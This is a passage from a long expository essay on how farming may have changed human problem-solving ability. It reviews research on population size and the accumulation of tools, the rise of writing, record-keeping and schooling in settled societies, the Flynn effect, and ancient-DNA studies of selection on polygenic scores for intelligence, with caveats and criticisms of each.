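Collard and colleagues offer three explanations. Farming itself may change which pressures shape a toolkit. Foragers may have stronger customs of sharing information, which would protect small groups from losses. Or population may matter only above some size, perhaps around 12,000 people, about the size of the largest forager group in their sample. If so, farming would have brought many societies into the range where extra people improve technology.

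The positive results also have other possible explanations. Better tools feed more people, as in the Malthusian half of Kremer's model, so a large population may be the result of a rich toolkit. Larger societies also tend to have specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, who become skilled by practising one craft all day. Neither positive study allowed for this. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* disputes that the Pacific data support Henrich's model.

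Models differ on how large the effect should be. In Henrich's equation, having ten times as many learners adds only 2.3*b* to the change in skill per generation. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models how tools accumulate and disappear. In its model, the number of tools a society can sustain rises with the square of its population, or with the fourth power for tools that combine earlier ones. Two groups of equal size that stayed separate would together have at most twice as many tools as one group alone, but if they merged, they could sustain four times as many as one group, or sixteen times as many combined tools.

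### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Experimenters can vary only the size of a group, which avoids the question of whether larger populations led to better tools or the reverse. In 2013 Maxime Derex and three colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could then copy one another over repeated rounds. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep both tools in use.

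Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) ran two experiments with ten "generations" of learners, in which each learner saw the work of either one or five people from the previous generation. In the first, beginners reproduced a picture with image-editing software. Performance improved over the generations when learners could study five predecessors, but not when they could study only one. The second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Their successors lost the skill, and they lost it faster when they had only one person to learn from. In the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five predecessors to learn from outperformed everyone with one.

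Having more people to copy does not always help. Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) asked 543 people to make paper planes after seeing one, two or four planes from the previous generation. Flight distances increased over the generations only when people saw a single plane. Those who saw more had better planes available, but may have had too much to take in and failed to copy the best. In Henrich's terms, *a* had increased along with *N*.

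The pattern of contact matters as well as the number of people. In a 2016 experiment, Derex and Boyd compared fully connected groups, in which everyone could see everyone else's solutions, with partly connected groups of the same size. The fully connected groups soon converged on whatever was working best at the time. The partly connected groups kept working on several approaches, and some found complex solutions that no fully connected group reached. This is the main experimental support for Henrich and Muthukrishna's view that societies can have too much contact.

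These experiments last hours, with tiny groups. In Henrich's equation, 16 learners can sustain only skills with *a*/*b* below about 3.35, so the results cannot show that 800 Tasmanians were too few to keep making warm clothes. The results do support the mechanism, at least for tasks where learners can recognise the best performer and follow what that person did.

Henrich and Muthukrishna extend the idea to whole societies with the collective brain hypothesis, which holds that a society's inventiveness depends on its size, how well its people are connected, how they pass on what they know, and how differently they think. They cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940 in which people in more populous counties produced more inventions per head, and more still where surnames were more varied, which the researchers took as a sign of mixed backgrounds. People with the same surname also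 patented more when they lived in a more diverse county. Part of this could be migration, since able people may move to lively places, though the researchers tried to account for that by using immigration that depended on accidents such as the route of a railway.

The laboratory evidence does not have that problem. Participants had the same kind of brains in every condition, but their achievements still depended on how many people they could learn from and how they were connected. A society can therefore gain or lose problem-solving power without any change in its members' brains, whether or not this happened in Tasmania. Early farmers who lived closer together and met more often could have preserved harder techniques than their foraging ancestors did, even with no greater individual ability.

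## Writing, record-keeping and schooling in settled societies

In the experiments on group size, people could learn only from other people's work. Settled societies eventually also recorded knowledge with counting systems and writing, and later taught it in schools. These let a society keep more knowledge than its members could remember, and also made individual members better at some kinds of thinking. But writing appeared thousands of years after farming, and schooling for most children began only in the last two centuries.

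### From stored grain to written accounts

Farming made full-time specialists easier to support because grain can be stored for long periods. If a household grows a tenth more than it eats, ten such households can feed an eleventh that makes pots, serves a temple or keeps accounts. Some foragers on rich coasts stored enough fish to support specialists too, but grain is easier to divide into equal measures and to collect as tax.

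When people owe grain to a common store, somebody has to keep track of who has delivered it. People in Southwest Asia were making small clay tokens by about 7500 BCE, and many archaeologists think at least some were for counting goods. By about 3500 BCE officials were sealing tokens inside hollow clay balls, and soon afterwards they were pressing number signs into flat tablets. By about 3300 BCE scribes in Uruk, a city in southern Mesopotamia, had added signs for goods and offices. Most of the surviving tablets are accounts, and most of the rest are word lists that trainees probably copied. Scribes began to write down hymns and stories only around 2600 BCE.

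Written numbers became more general over the same period. In Uruk, a small round mark stood for ten of the basic unit when a scribe counted sheep, but for six when he measured barley. By about 2000 BCE, Mesopotamian scribes had a place-value notation, in which a sign's value depends on its position, as in our numerals. A scribe could then use one multiplication table for sheep, barley and silver.

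People invented writing independently at least three times, and each time they had been farming for about six thousand years.

| Region | Early farming | Early writing | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | about 9500 BCE | about 3300 BCE | 6,200 |
| China | about 7000 BCE | about 1250 BCE | 5,750 |
| Mesoamerica | about 7000 BCE | about 600 BCE | 6,400 |

These dates are rough, because farming began gradually and the earliest writing may have been on materials that rotted. Even so, in Southwest Asia the time between the start of farming and the first writing was longer than the 5,300 years since writing appeared.

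### Nine traits of societies in thirty places

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, tested whether writing develops together with the other features of large settled societies. They built a databank, Seshat, covering 30 places, three in each of ten world regions. For each place they listed the polities (independent political units, from villages to empires) that held it at every century mark, from as early as 9600 BCE to as late as 1900 CE.

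The researchers recorded 51 variables and combined them into nine traits: population, territory, size of the largest town, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, record-keeping, kinds of text, and money. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these traits that captures the most variation between polities. If the traits were unrelated, the best sum would capture about a ninth, or 11 per cent. The actual sum captured 77 per cent, and all nine traits contributed about equally.

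They also checked whether the pattern held across regions that had developed separately. They left out one region, estimated how the traits go together in the others, and used that to predict each trait in the missing region. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Overall, population scored 0.84, kinds of text 0.73 and record-keeping 0.59. The typical score was 0.91 for North America but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia. Both regions had few polities to predict.

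Turchin and colleagues interpret the sum as a measure of the roles, institutions and technologies that let large numbers of people act together. This capacity overlaps with a society's effective intelligence, but an empire could score highly and still solve its problems badly. The measure also leaves out some complicated practices of small societies, such as the Aranda of Australia's elaborate rules about who can marry whom. Since the records begin with farming, they cannot show how farmers differed from the foragers before them.

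Polities often kept writing and money after they shrank. People in central Italy had writing, texts and coins before Rome's rise, and still had them after its fall. Turchin and colleagues suggest that keeping such tools helps a society recover its former size. Writing can disappear, though, as bone tools did in Tasmania. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* that the databank records writing on the Kachi Plain in Pakistan in 2500 BCE and then none until 300 BCE.

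### Growth in size, then in record-keeping

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, reanalysed the same data to find out which traits change first, which a single measure of complexity does not show. They count 285 distinct polities in the 414 data points, which Turchin's team had described as 414 polities.

The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most variation left over from the first, and it accounts for only 6 per cent of the total. A polity scores high on it if its writing, texts and money are advanced for its size, and low if it is large but keeps poor records. As overall complexity rises, the average score on this component falls, then rises, then falls again.

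Shin and colleagues conclude that polities first grow mainly in size. At what they call the Scale Threshold, further growth seems to require better records and means of exchange, so those improve faster for a while. Beyond an Information Threshold, polities again grow mainly in size. Upper Egypt was near the Scale Threshold in about 3600 BCE, a few centuries before the first Egyptian writing. Susiana, in what is now southwestern Iran, was near the Information Threshold in about 3000 BCE, when its scribes were using the proto-Elamite script. The Kansai region of Japan was near the Information Threshold in 400 CE and past it by 500. By 600 it had a palace, a national treasury, and a script and fiscal policies modelled on China's.

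If this sequence is right, population and stored knowledge helped each other grow, because larger populations needed records and records made it possible to govern still more people.

The evidence for the final stage is weaker than for the others. Seshat's variables suit premodern states, and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that polities may look alike in this stage because they have reached the top of the scales. A state with the highest possible score for writing can increase its scores only on other traits, such as size, so the scoring could partly explain why size takes the lead again.

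The Americas are also a difficult case. Of the six American places in the sample, only Cuzco under the Inca passed the Information Threshold, and the Inca kept records with knotted strings called quipus instead of writing. The researchers suspect that most American polities stayed small because they had no animals to carry heavy loads. But the sample omits the Maya, who had a full writing system in kingdoms far smaller than the Inca empire. Including them would test the claim that sophisticated record-keeping never occurs in small societies.

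### Disputes over the data

About 3,700 of the 21,000 values in Turchin's data were missing. Dropping every incomplete row would have removed nearly half of the dataset's rows and left only one from Australia and Oceania. The team instead used multiple imputation, which fills the gaps many times with different plausible values and checks how much the results change.

Nicholas Tosh and two colleagues objected that the method had produced some implausible values and that researchers would do better to estimate ranges by hand. They also wanted population density included as a separate trait. In *Reply to Tosh et al*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues answered that there were few implausible values and that estimating by hand would introduce hidden biases. They added that density is hard to interpret, since a small, simple society can be dense if it has plenty of food. The reply is convincing about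 density. On missing values, it relies on the team's own checks, which had found that the way they filled the gaps hardly affected the main result.

The harshest criticism concerned a 2019 paper by Harvey Whitehouse and others on the Seshat team, who argued that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become very large. Beheim and colleagues found that in 490 of the 801 observations, it was unknown whether people held this belief, and the analysis had counted all 490 as if they did not. When they left those observations out, the order reversed and the belief came first. Whitehouse's team retracted the paper. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, a corrected version, reports that the main findings did not change significantly.

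The 2018 study of complexity did not make the mistake of counting missing values as absences, but its coding may still have been careless. In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues found that the data posted with the religion paper listed no expert as having checked the entries for 63 per cent of polities. The Seshat team said the posted records were inaccurate, and added more names. The critics also complain that the 2018 article described all its data as checked by experts, while its supplement said they were checked "when possible" or "when necessary". Several of the critics work on a competing database of religious history, but readers can check this complaint by comparing the article with its supplement.

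Literate societies left written records of their judges, taxes and armies, so researchers may identify more such traits in them than in similar societies without writing. This would exaggerate the correlation between writing and other traits. It could hardly produce the whole correlation, though, because archaeologists can estimate the size of a town or find a road without texts.

### What a year of school adds to IQ

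For individuals, the best evidence comes from modern schools. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe formal education as an efficient way to give children a culture's accumulated knowledge and thinking tools. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of whether schooling also raises IQ. Their 142 estimates, from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, showed gains of roughly 1 to 5 points per extra year of schooling, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*.

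The size of the gain depended on the comparison.

| People compared | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 |
| Pupils with and without an extra year of basic schooling after a change in policy | 2.06 |
| People with more and less later education, allowing for an earlier test score | 1.20 |

The cut-off date makes a good natural experiment because two children born a few weeks apart can differ by a year of school. Policy changes work in a similar way. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes how researchers compared the scores of more than 100,000 men who took an IQ test for military service at 19, and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per year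 of school. Estimates from single studies range from 1 to 10.8 points, according to *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*.

The estimate of 1.20 points is the least secure. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* treats it as the effect of higher education and questions whether there is any real effect. An early test measures ability imperfectly, so people with the same score may still differ in ability on average if they come from different groups. Suppose future students have an average ability of 110 and future school-leavers an average of 95, and 80 per cent of the variance in each group's scores reflects real differences. Among people who score 105, the best estimate of true ability is 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 110 = 106 for a future student and 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 95 = 103 for a future school-leaver. If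 the students then have three more years of education, this 3-point difference will look like a gain of 1 point a year, even if the extra education did not raise their ability.

According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, higher scores could reflect knowledge, better strategies, practice at taking tests, or a general improvement in reasoning. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* used tests of 1,091 Scots at age 11 and again at about 70 to distinguish between these explanations. Those with more schooling did better on particular tests than their scores at 11 predicted, but there was no sign that schooling had raised the general factor that all the tests share. This suggests that schools teach a set of useful mental skills rather than making people better at everything. Those skills still count as individual ability in the sense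 used here, since they help people solve problems.

### Farmers with little schooling

Nearly everyone in those studies had spent years at school. The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia grow plantains, rice and manioc, and also hunt and fish. Schools reached their villages recently and unevenly, so neighbours of the same age can have very different amounts of schooling. In 2017 Michael Gurven and colleagues published a study of 919 Tsimane who took eight tests of attention, speed, memory and verbal fluency. People with more schooling did better at every age. Part of the difference may have existed before school, because quicker children may stay in school longer and families near a town may differ in other ways.

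Some Tsimane adults can count much further than others. Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi (2022) asked 30 of them to match a set of objects with an equal number of other objects. They matched small sets exactly and larger ones only roughly, and none stayed exact beyond the highest number they could count to. Number words are a cultural tool, and they seem to make it possible to think about exact large quantities, not just talk about them.

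Unschooled farmers can also approach a test question differently. In the early 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria told villagers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north are white and that a certain place is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many unschooled villagers would not answer because they had never been there, which is a reasonable response in daily life but earns no marks on a test.

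Schooled people would be at a disadvantage on tests from other societies. Baron (2016) reports in *Are humans getting smarter?* that the psychologist Richard Nisbett began a lecture by asking whether ash saplings or locust branches make better arrows in spring, a question suited to nineteenth-century Plains Indians. Comparisons like these make it hard to say whether schooling made people more able overall or better at what schooled societies need.

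### The Flynn effect and its reversal

The same problem affects the Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores. Psychologists detect it by giving the same people an old test and a new one. Someone who scores 100 on the new test might score 107 or 108 on an old test whose average was set 25 years earlier.

In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined IQ test results from nearly four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by about 2.8 points a decade overall, with gains of about 4.1 points on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems but only 2.1 on tests of learned knowledge. The larger gain in reasoning is surprising if schools mainly teach facts.

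At 2.8 points a decade, IQ scores rise 28 points in a century, nearly two standard deviations, so the average person of 1910 would score about 72 today. If the whole gain were in general ability, that score would be low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Flynn thought this absurd, because people of that time managed farms, businesses and armies. He argued that people had learned from modern life to sort things into abstract categories and reason about hypothetical cases. Someone in 1900, asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, might say that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns credit on the test is that both are mammals.

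Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) found evidence that scores from different decades do not measure quite the same thing. If only the underlying abilities had risen, each subtest should have improved in line with how strongly it depends on them. In the five data sets they examined, the gains did not fit that pattern. Others give more weight to better nutrition, less childhood disease and smaller families, which could have improved the brain itself. These explanations can all be partly true. If the gains from successive years of school add up, which nobody has established, five more years at 2 points each would add 10 points, about a third of the rise over a century.

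Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied the recent reversal among Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991, whose test scores rose until about the 1975 birth year and then declined. They found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so the decline cannot be due to less able parents having more children, or to immigration. Something in the environment must have changed, though the study does not show what.

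Average test performance can change a lot without genetic change, so later farming societies could have raised it through schooling and new habits of thought. Because such a change can reverse within a generation, it is weak evidence about the brains of early farmers. Most people in later farming societies had no chance to benefit from schooling or these new habits. Mesopotamian schools trained a small class of scribes, and even in 1820 only about one adult in eight worldwide could read. During the six thousand years of farming before writing, any rise in farmers' individual ability must have come from genes, health, or what they learned by watching and talking to one another.

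## Ancient DNA from 15,836 West Eurasians

Ancient DNA offers fairly direct evidence on whether genes changed in ways that could have made farmers more able. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years, and of 6,438 living people. It found that genetic variants associated with higher intelligence-test scores today became more common over the last ten thousand years, but it is much less clear that people became more intelligent as a result.

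### Telling selection from migration

A variant is one of the versions of the DNA found at a given place in the genome. Each person inherits two copies of nearly every part of the genome, one from each parent. Natural selection makes a variant more common if it helps its carriers leave more surviving children. Variants can also spread because migrants bring them, or through luck in who has children, which geneticists call drift. Migration has a large effect in Europe, where farmers from Anatolia largely replaced the local foragers from about 6500 BCE and herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea arrived after about 3000 BCE.

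Suppose a variant has a frequency of 10 per cent among foragers and 40 per cent among incoming farmers. If the two groups mix equally, its frequency in their descendants will be 25 per cent without any selection. If it is 32 per cent three thousand years later in people with the same mix of ancestry, something other than mixing must explain the extra 7 points. One such rise could be chance, but if the variant keeps rising in many places with different histories, selection is the more likely cause.

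Akbari and colleagues do not try to reconstruct who mixed with whom. They measure how similar each genome is to every other and enter the results in a large table, the relatedness matrix. For each of 9.7 million variants they then fit the equation

ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) = *α* + *st* + *g*

Here *p* is the variant's frequency in the population a person came from, *t* is the date, and *α* sets the present-day level. People with similar genomes have similar values of *g*, which therefore accounts for the effects of migration and drift. The selection coefficient *s* measures any steady trend that remains. If *s* is 1 per cent, someone with two copies of the variant leaves about 1 per cent more surviving children than someone with none. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which steady selection changes by the same amount each generation.

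The researchers count time in units of two generations, or 58 years, so ten thousand years is about 172 units. Among the places in the genome where they detected selection, the median selection coefficient was 0.86 per cent per unit. Over 172 units this adds 1.48 to the log-odds of a variant's frequency, enough to raise it from 3.3 per cent to 13 per cent.

The raw statistics were too large, partly because filling gaps in damaged DNA introduces biases, so the researchers needed a stricter cut-off than usual, which they chose using data from living people. Variants with stronger signs of selection were more likely to affect some measured trait today, but this likelihood levelled off at about five times the rate for random variants. If many false positives had remained beyond that point, a stricter cut-off should have raised the rate further. Simulations supported this reasoning.

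By this standard, 479 places in the genome (loci) each have a more than 99 per cent probability of having been under selection. At a looser cut-off, at which half the hits are expected to be false, the count suggests at least 3,800 real cases. The researchers confirmed only 18 of 38 loci from earlier scans, and they attribute most of the failures to migration that those scans did not correct for.

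Even so, directional selection, which steadily makes a variant more or less common, accounts for only about 2 per cent of the change in variant frequencies. Most of the rest came from migration, drift and selection that changed direction.

### From single variants to a polygenic score

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence-test results, each very slightly. To find them, researchers compare the genomes of many thousands of living people and estimate how much the average result differs with each extra copy of a variant. A polygenic score uses these estimates as weights, multiplying each by the number of copies a person has and adding up the results. For example, someone with two copies of a variant weighted 0.03, one copy of a variant weighted −0.02 and no copies of a third would score (2 × 0.03) − 0.02 = 0.04. Real scores add up hundreds or thousands of such terms.

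Akbari and colleagues computed scores for every ancient person in the same way and fitted a line through time, again using the relatedness matrix to allow for ancestry. The slope is the change in the average score over ten thousand years, in SDs of living people's scores. They repeated the test using only the direction of each variant's effect, and ran a third test that compared effects with selection coefficients across the whole genome. Of 563 sets of weights, 44 gave significant results on all three tests.

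| Score for | Change over ten millennia (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 | 0.10 |
| Household income | +1.12 | 0.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 | 0.13 |
| Intelligence tests | +0.74 | 0.12 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 | 0.13 |
| Smoking | −0.68 | 0.13 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 | 0.12 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 | 0.13 |

Most of the rise in the scores for intelligence tests, income and schooling happened more than 2,000 years ago. The researchers found no signal for brain volume, although variants for larger brains and for longer schooling overlap somewhat today.

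A score can move this far even if the frequency of each variant barely changes. With 1,000 equally weighted variants, each at a frequency of 50 per cent, the average score would rise by 0.74 SD if each score-raising variant reached just 50.8 per cent. That would mean a selection coefficient of about 0.02 per cent per variant, far too small to detect when the standard error is 0.17 per cent. This fits the finding that the variants with the strongest individual signs of selection were no more likely than others to affect psychiatric traits. Akbari and colleagues had to remove between 449 and 1,056 loci before the signals for intelligence, income and schooling disappeared.

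Scores built from so many small shifts are also easy to bias. If the errors were correlated with the weights, an error of less than one percentage point per variant would produce a false trend of the same size.

### Errors in the weights

Height shows how such errors arise. Suppose people in one region are taller because they eat better as children. Any variant common there will seem to increase height, even if it does nothing. Scores built on these false effects will differ between regions, and researchers may mistake the difference for selection. In 2019 a team that included the geneticists Shamil Sunyaev, Iain Mathieson and David Reich, who runs the laboratory where Akbari works, showed that such biases had exaggerated earlier evidence of selection for height in Europe.

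Akbari and colleagues tested their correction for relatedness on height. A simple regression of the height score on date gave a trend with a P value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹. (A P value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) With the correction, the P value was 0.21, so the trend was no longer significant. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (Irving-Pease and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 1,600 ancient genomes, likewise links the height difference between northern and southern Europe to steppe ancestry rather than selection.

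The correction removes ancestry from the ancient scores, but the weights could still contain errors. To check them, the researchers took weights for years of schooling from a study of East Asians. Regional differences among East Asians are unrelated to those in Europe, so any bias from European geography should disappear with these weights. The rise in West Eurasia remained on all three tests, with P values from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻¹². This is the best evidence that the trend in the schooling score is real.

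Another problem is that parents' variants can affect a child through the home. If parents with a certain variant read more to their children, the variant will seem to help the child even when the child does not inherit it. Family studies can separate this effect from that of the child's own genes because each parent passes on one of two copies at random. With weights from such studies, the three tests for schooling gave P values of 0.027, 0.015 and 0.029. These results are marginal because the team tried 34 traits, which lowers the threshold for significance to about 0.0015. The three tests also tend to give similar results, so together they are not much stronger evidence than one. But family studies are small, and a real effect could easily look this weak.

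The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev has stressed a related problem in living people. Genetic scores for education predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, so the scores partly reflect family background.

Both checks were for years of schooling, because that trait had the largest studies. They support the result for intelligence tests only indirectly, through the overlap between the two traits.

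### What was selection acting on?

Household incomes and intelligence tests did not exist in 5000 BCE, so selection must have acted on something else that the same variants affected. The trait that selection acts on can be very different from the one a genetic score measures. For example, an immune variant that makes people with two copies 19 times as likely to have coeliac disease or gluten sensitivity rose in frequency from about 0 to 20 per cent in the last 4,000 years, even though wheat was common in the region. It probably spread because it protected people against some infection. A score for coeliac disease would correctly show that risk variants had spread, but it would be wrong to conclude that selection had favoured the disease.

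Something similar could have happened with intelligence. Akbari and colleagues point out that the variants that reduced diabetes-related traits overlap heavily with those that raise the scores for schooling, income and intelligence. If selection acted only on body fat, the other scores would have moved too. For example, with a genetic correlation of −0.3 between body fat and schooling, the 1.04 SD fall in the body fat score would raise the schooling score by about 0.31 SD, half of the observed change. Selection on schooling could also have lowered the body fat score, and the data do not show which trait selection acted on.

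The researchers also split the schooling score into a cognitive part and a non-cognitive part, which covers traits such as persistence. Both scores rose, with no significant difference between them. The score for household income rose more than the score for intelligence tests, which would be odd if selection had mainly favored reasoning ability.

The weights also come from people who grew up in industrial societies, so a variant that helps a child sit still in class might have done nothing for a Neolithic herder. Hawks adds in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that many variants in a score only mark a nearby variant that causes the effect. The two are inherited together in living Europeans, but may not have been 8,000 years ago, in which case the score would count markers that don't indicate the causal variant.

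### Why 0.74 SD is not 11 IQ points

The 0.74 is in standard deviations of the score, which explains only a small part of the differences in IQ. Multiplying it by 15, the SD of IQ scores, therefore doesn't show a change of 11 IQ points.

The predicted change in a trait, in SDs, is the change in the score multiplied by the correlation between score and trait. The correlation is the square root of the share of variance that the score explains. *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* puts that share at about 5.2 per cent for a score based on some 270,000 people. If it is 5 per cent, the correlation is 0.22 and the change is

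0.74 × 0.22 × 15 ≈ 2.5 IQ points

The score includes only some of the variants that affect the trait. If heritability is 0.5 and the whole genetic component moved as far as the score did, the correlation becomes √0.5, or 0.71, and the change is about 8 points.

Neither figure is a limit on the true change. The variants outside the score may have changed in frequency more than those in it, or in the opposite direction. If some of the weights reflect family background, the true change could be below 2.5 points. Both calculations also assume that the variants had the same effects in prehistory as in schooled societies, which nobody can check.

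Ten thousand years is about 345 generations of 29 years, so the average score rose by about 0.002 SD per generation. On the larger estimate, that is about 0.02 IQ points per generation, too little for any parent to notice. On the smaller estimate, the gain over the whole period is less than the average gain per decade from the Flynn effect in the twentieth century.

Even a small rise in the average can noticeably increase the share of people at the top of the range. If the average rose by 2.5 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above today's 145 would have multiplied by about 1.8. A rise of 8 points, the generous estimate, would have multiplied it by about six. But the population had grown at least seventeenfold by the year 1, so population growth probably added more such people than the change in ability did, even if the average rose by 8 points.

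A score is nearly useless for estimating one person's IQ. When it explains 5 per cent of the variance, the remaining variation has an SD of 14.6 IQ points, compared with 15 overall. *Inferring intelligence of ancient people* tries to estimate the IQs of ancient individuals, including members of the Jomon culture of Japan. Even if the score's weights worked perfectly in ancient Japan, the 95 per cent range around each estimate would extend almost 29 points either way.

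### The reverse trend in Iceland

In twentieth-century Iceland, selection worked against the variants linked to longer schooling. Akbari and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Augustine Kong and others of about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher schooling scores had fewer children, and the average score fell by about 0.010 SD per decade.

The ancient rise of 0.63 SD over ten millennia averages 0.00063 SD per decade, so the Icelandic decline was about sixteen times as fast. At that pace, the decline would undo the ancient rise in 630 years. A few generations in one country cannot establish a long-term trend, but they show that the same variants can go from an advantage to a disadvantage when people change how they live. Icelanders were getting far more schooling during those decades, so the score can fall while education rises.

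### Other studies of ancient genomes

In an earlier study, *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* (2022), Kuijpers, Domínguez-Andrés and colleagues computed scores for 827 ancient Europeans and 250 living ones. Scores for intelligence and schooling were flat or falling before farming and rose from the Neolithic onwards. The researchers related each score to the sample's age without adjusting for ancestry.

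Kuijpers and colleagues found the largest changes between the last foragers and the first farmers, and again between ancient and living people. The first change coincides with the arrival of farmers from Anatolia, so it could simply reflect one population replacing another that had different variants. They acknowledge that the second could partly reflect the poorer quality of ancient DNA. Their scores hardly moved between these two changes, when Akbari and colleagues find selection. The two studies agree that scores rose over the whole period, but they disagree about when the rise happened.

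Kuijpers and colleagues looked for selection by testing whether the variants for each trait differed between periods more than random variants did. The variants for intelligence and schooling did differ more than random ones between foragers and farmers. This is better evidence of selection than the trend itself, since migration should affect random variants too. But the test measures only how much frequencies differ, and the differences could have arisen while the ancestors of the two groups lived apart, before either had farmed. The researchers write that rising scores do not necessarily mean selection for higher intelligence, although elsewhere in the paper they treat such selection as confirmed.

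The result depends on which variants go into the score. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* covers 3,244 ancient West Eurasians who lived between about 18,800 and 150 years ago. A score for general cognition rose over time, but a score for language, built from stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in early human evolution, stayed flat. Hayley Mountford and colleagues (2025) likewise found no trend in variants linked to dyslexia over the past 15,000 years in northern Europe. Smaller samples can miss a weak trend, but these results do not support the idea that every ability useful in school improved together.

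Davide Piffer reported in 2025 that genetic scores for intelligence and schooling had risen over time in some 1,200 ancient genomes from eastern Eurasia. His work is contentious because he has also used such scores to explain differences in average IQ between living populations, a use that most geneticists reject. *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, a 2026 preprint by Barton, Rohland and colleagues from Reich's laboratory, used stricter controls for ancestry. It examined 1,862 ancient East Eurasians and found 40 loci under selection. The signals of selection correlated strongly with those in the west, both for single variants and for complex traits. This correlation makes a similar rise in the east plausible but does not establish it, since the preprint's summary emphasises immunity and metabolism, not cognition.

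### Mathieson's reservations

In 2015, Mathieson led the first genome-wide search for selection in ancient Europeans. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) have since published a rival analysis, *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, which uses DNA from 7,244 ancient and living people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas. They calculated how common each variant should be in each population, given its mixture of ancestries, and looked for large departures from those expected frequencies. They found signs of selection at 31 loci, 24 of them in Europe.

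The gap between 24 and 479 is smaller than it looks. Colbran and colleagues say that the two analyses rank loci in a similar order and differ mainly in their cut-offs. They also think it likely that many more variants were under weak selection, as Akbari and colleagues report, but they list "how accurately those sweeps can be identified" among the unresolved questions. (A sweep is the spread of a favoured variant through a population.) Akbari and colleagues ran simulations in which drift, migration and several other kinds of selection failed to produce the pattern they saw in the real data, which supports their findings as far as the simulations resemble real history.

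The two groups disagree more about complex traits. Akbari and colleagues find that the score for waist-to-hip ratio fell by 0.76 SD over 10,000 years. Colbran and colleagues find strong selection keeping women's ratio stable, in Europe and elsewhere. Their test uses fewer variants and compares whole populations instead of following a trend through time, so both results might be correct. But body shape is much easier to measure than intelligence. If two careful methods give such different results for body shape, the exact figure of 0.74 SD for intelligence deserves less confidence than its small standard error suggests.

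Colbran and colleagues did not test any cognitive trait. When they used European weights on European samples, they found signs of directional selection on body mass index and bone density, but said they could not rule out errors in the weights. Their main test avoids that risk by leaving out samples from the region where the weights were estimated. Akbari and colleagues took a similar approach for schooling by applying East Asian weights to their West Eurasian samples.

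### Why the trend does not rank living populations

A trend over time in West Eurasia can't show how West Eurasians compare with other populations, which may have had the same trend, a larger one or none. The researchers also designed the analysis to remove average differences between ancestry groups, since migration would otherwise look like selection. The analysis therefore measures change among people of similar ancestry.

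Comparing the scores of living populations would not work either. Weights estimated in Europeans are less accurate in people with other ancestry, because different variants tend to be inherited together and some important variants are rare or missing in Europe. A lower average score in another population may therefore mean only that the score misses more of the variants that matter there. Schooling, health and income also differ between populations, and polygenic scores cannot account for their effects.

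### More people, more mutations

Akbari's results also bear on an older claim that farming sped up human evolution. In 2007 John Hawks and four colleagues argued that human evolution had accelerated greatly during the last 40,000 years, partly because the population had grown. They reasoned that more people produce more mutations, much as Kremer argued that more people produce more inventions.

Each of *N* people carries two copies of a gene. If the chance of a useful new mutation is *u* per copy, a generation produces 2*Nu* of them. Most disappear by chance, because the first carrier may have no children or may pass on the other copy. A mutation with selection coefficient *s* survives this early loss with a probability of roughly *s*, so about 2*Nus* go on to spread per generation. A population a hundred times larger therefore produces a hundred times as many successful mutations, which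 Hawks compares to buying a hundred times as many lottery tickets. New foods, diseases and ways of living also made more mutations useful.

The 2007 team had DNA only from living people. They looked for variants surrounded by long stretches of nearly identical DNA, a sign that the variant spread before reshuffling between generations could break up those stretches. They found hundreds that had arisen in the past 40,000 years. If evolution had always gone at that pace, hundreds of older variants would have reached everybody by now, leaving wide regions of the genome with almost no variation. Such regions are very rare, so the pace must have increased.

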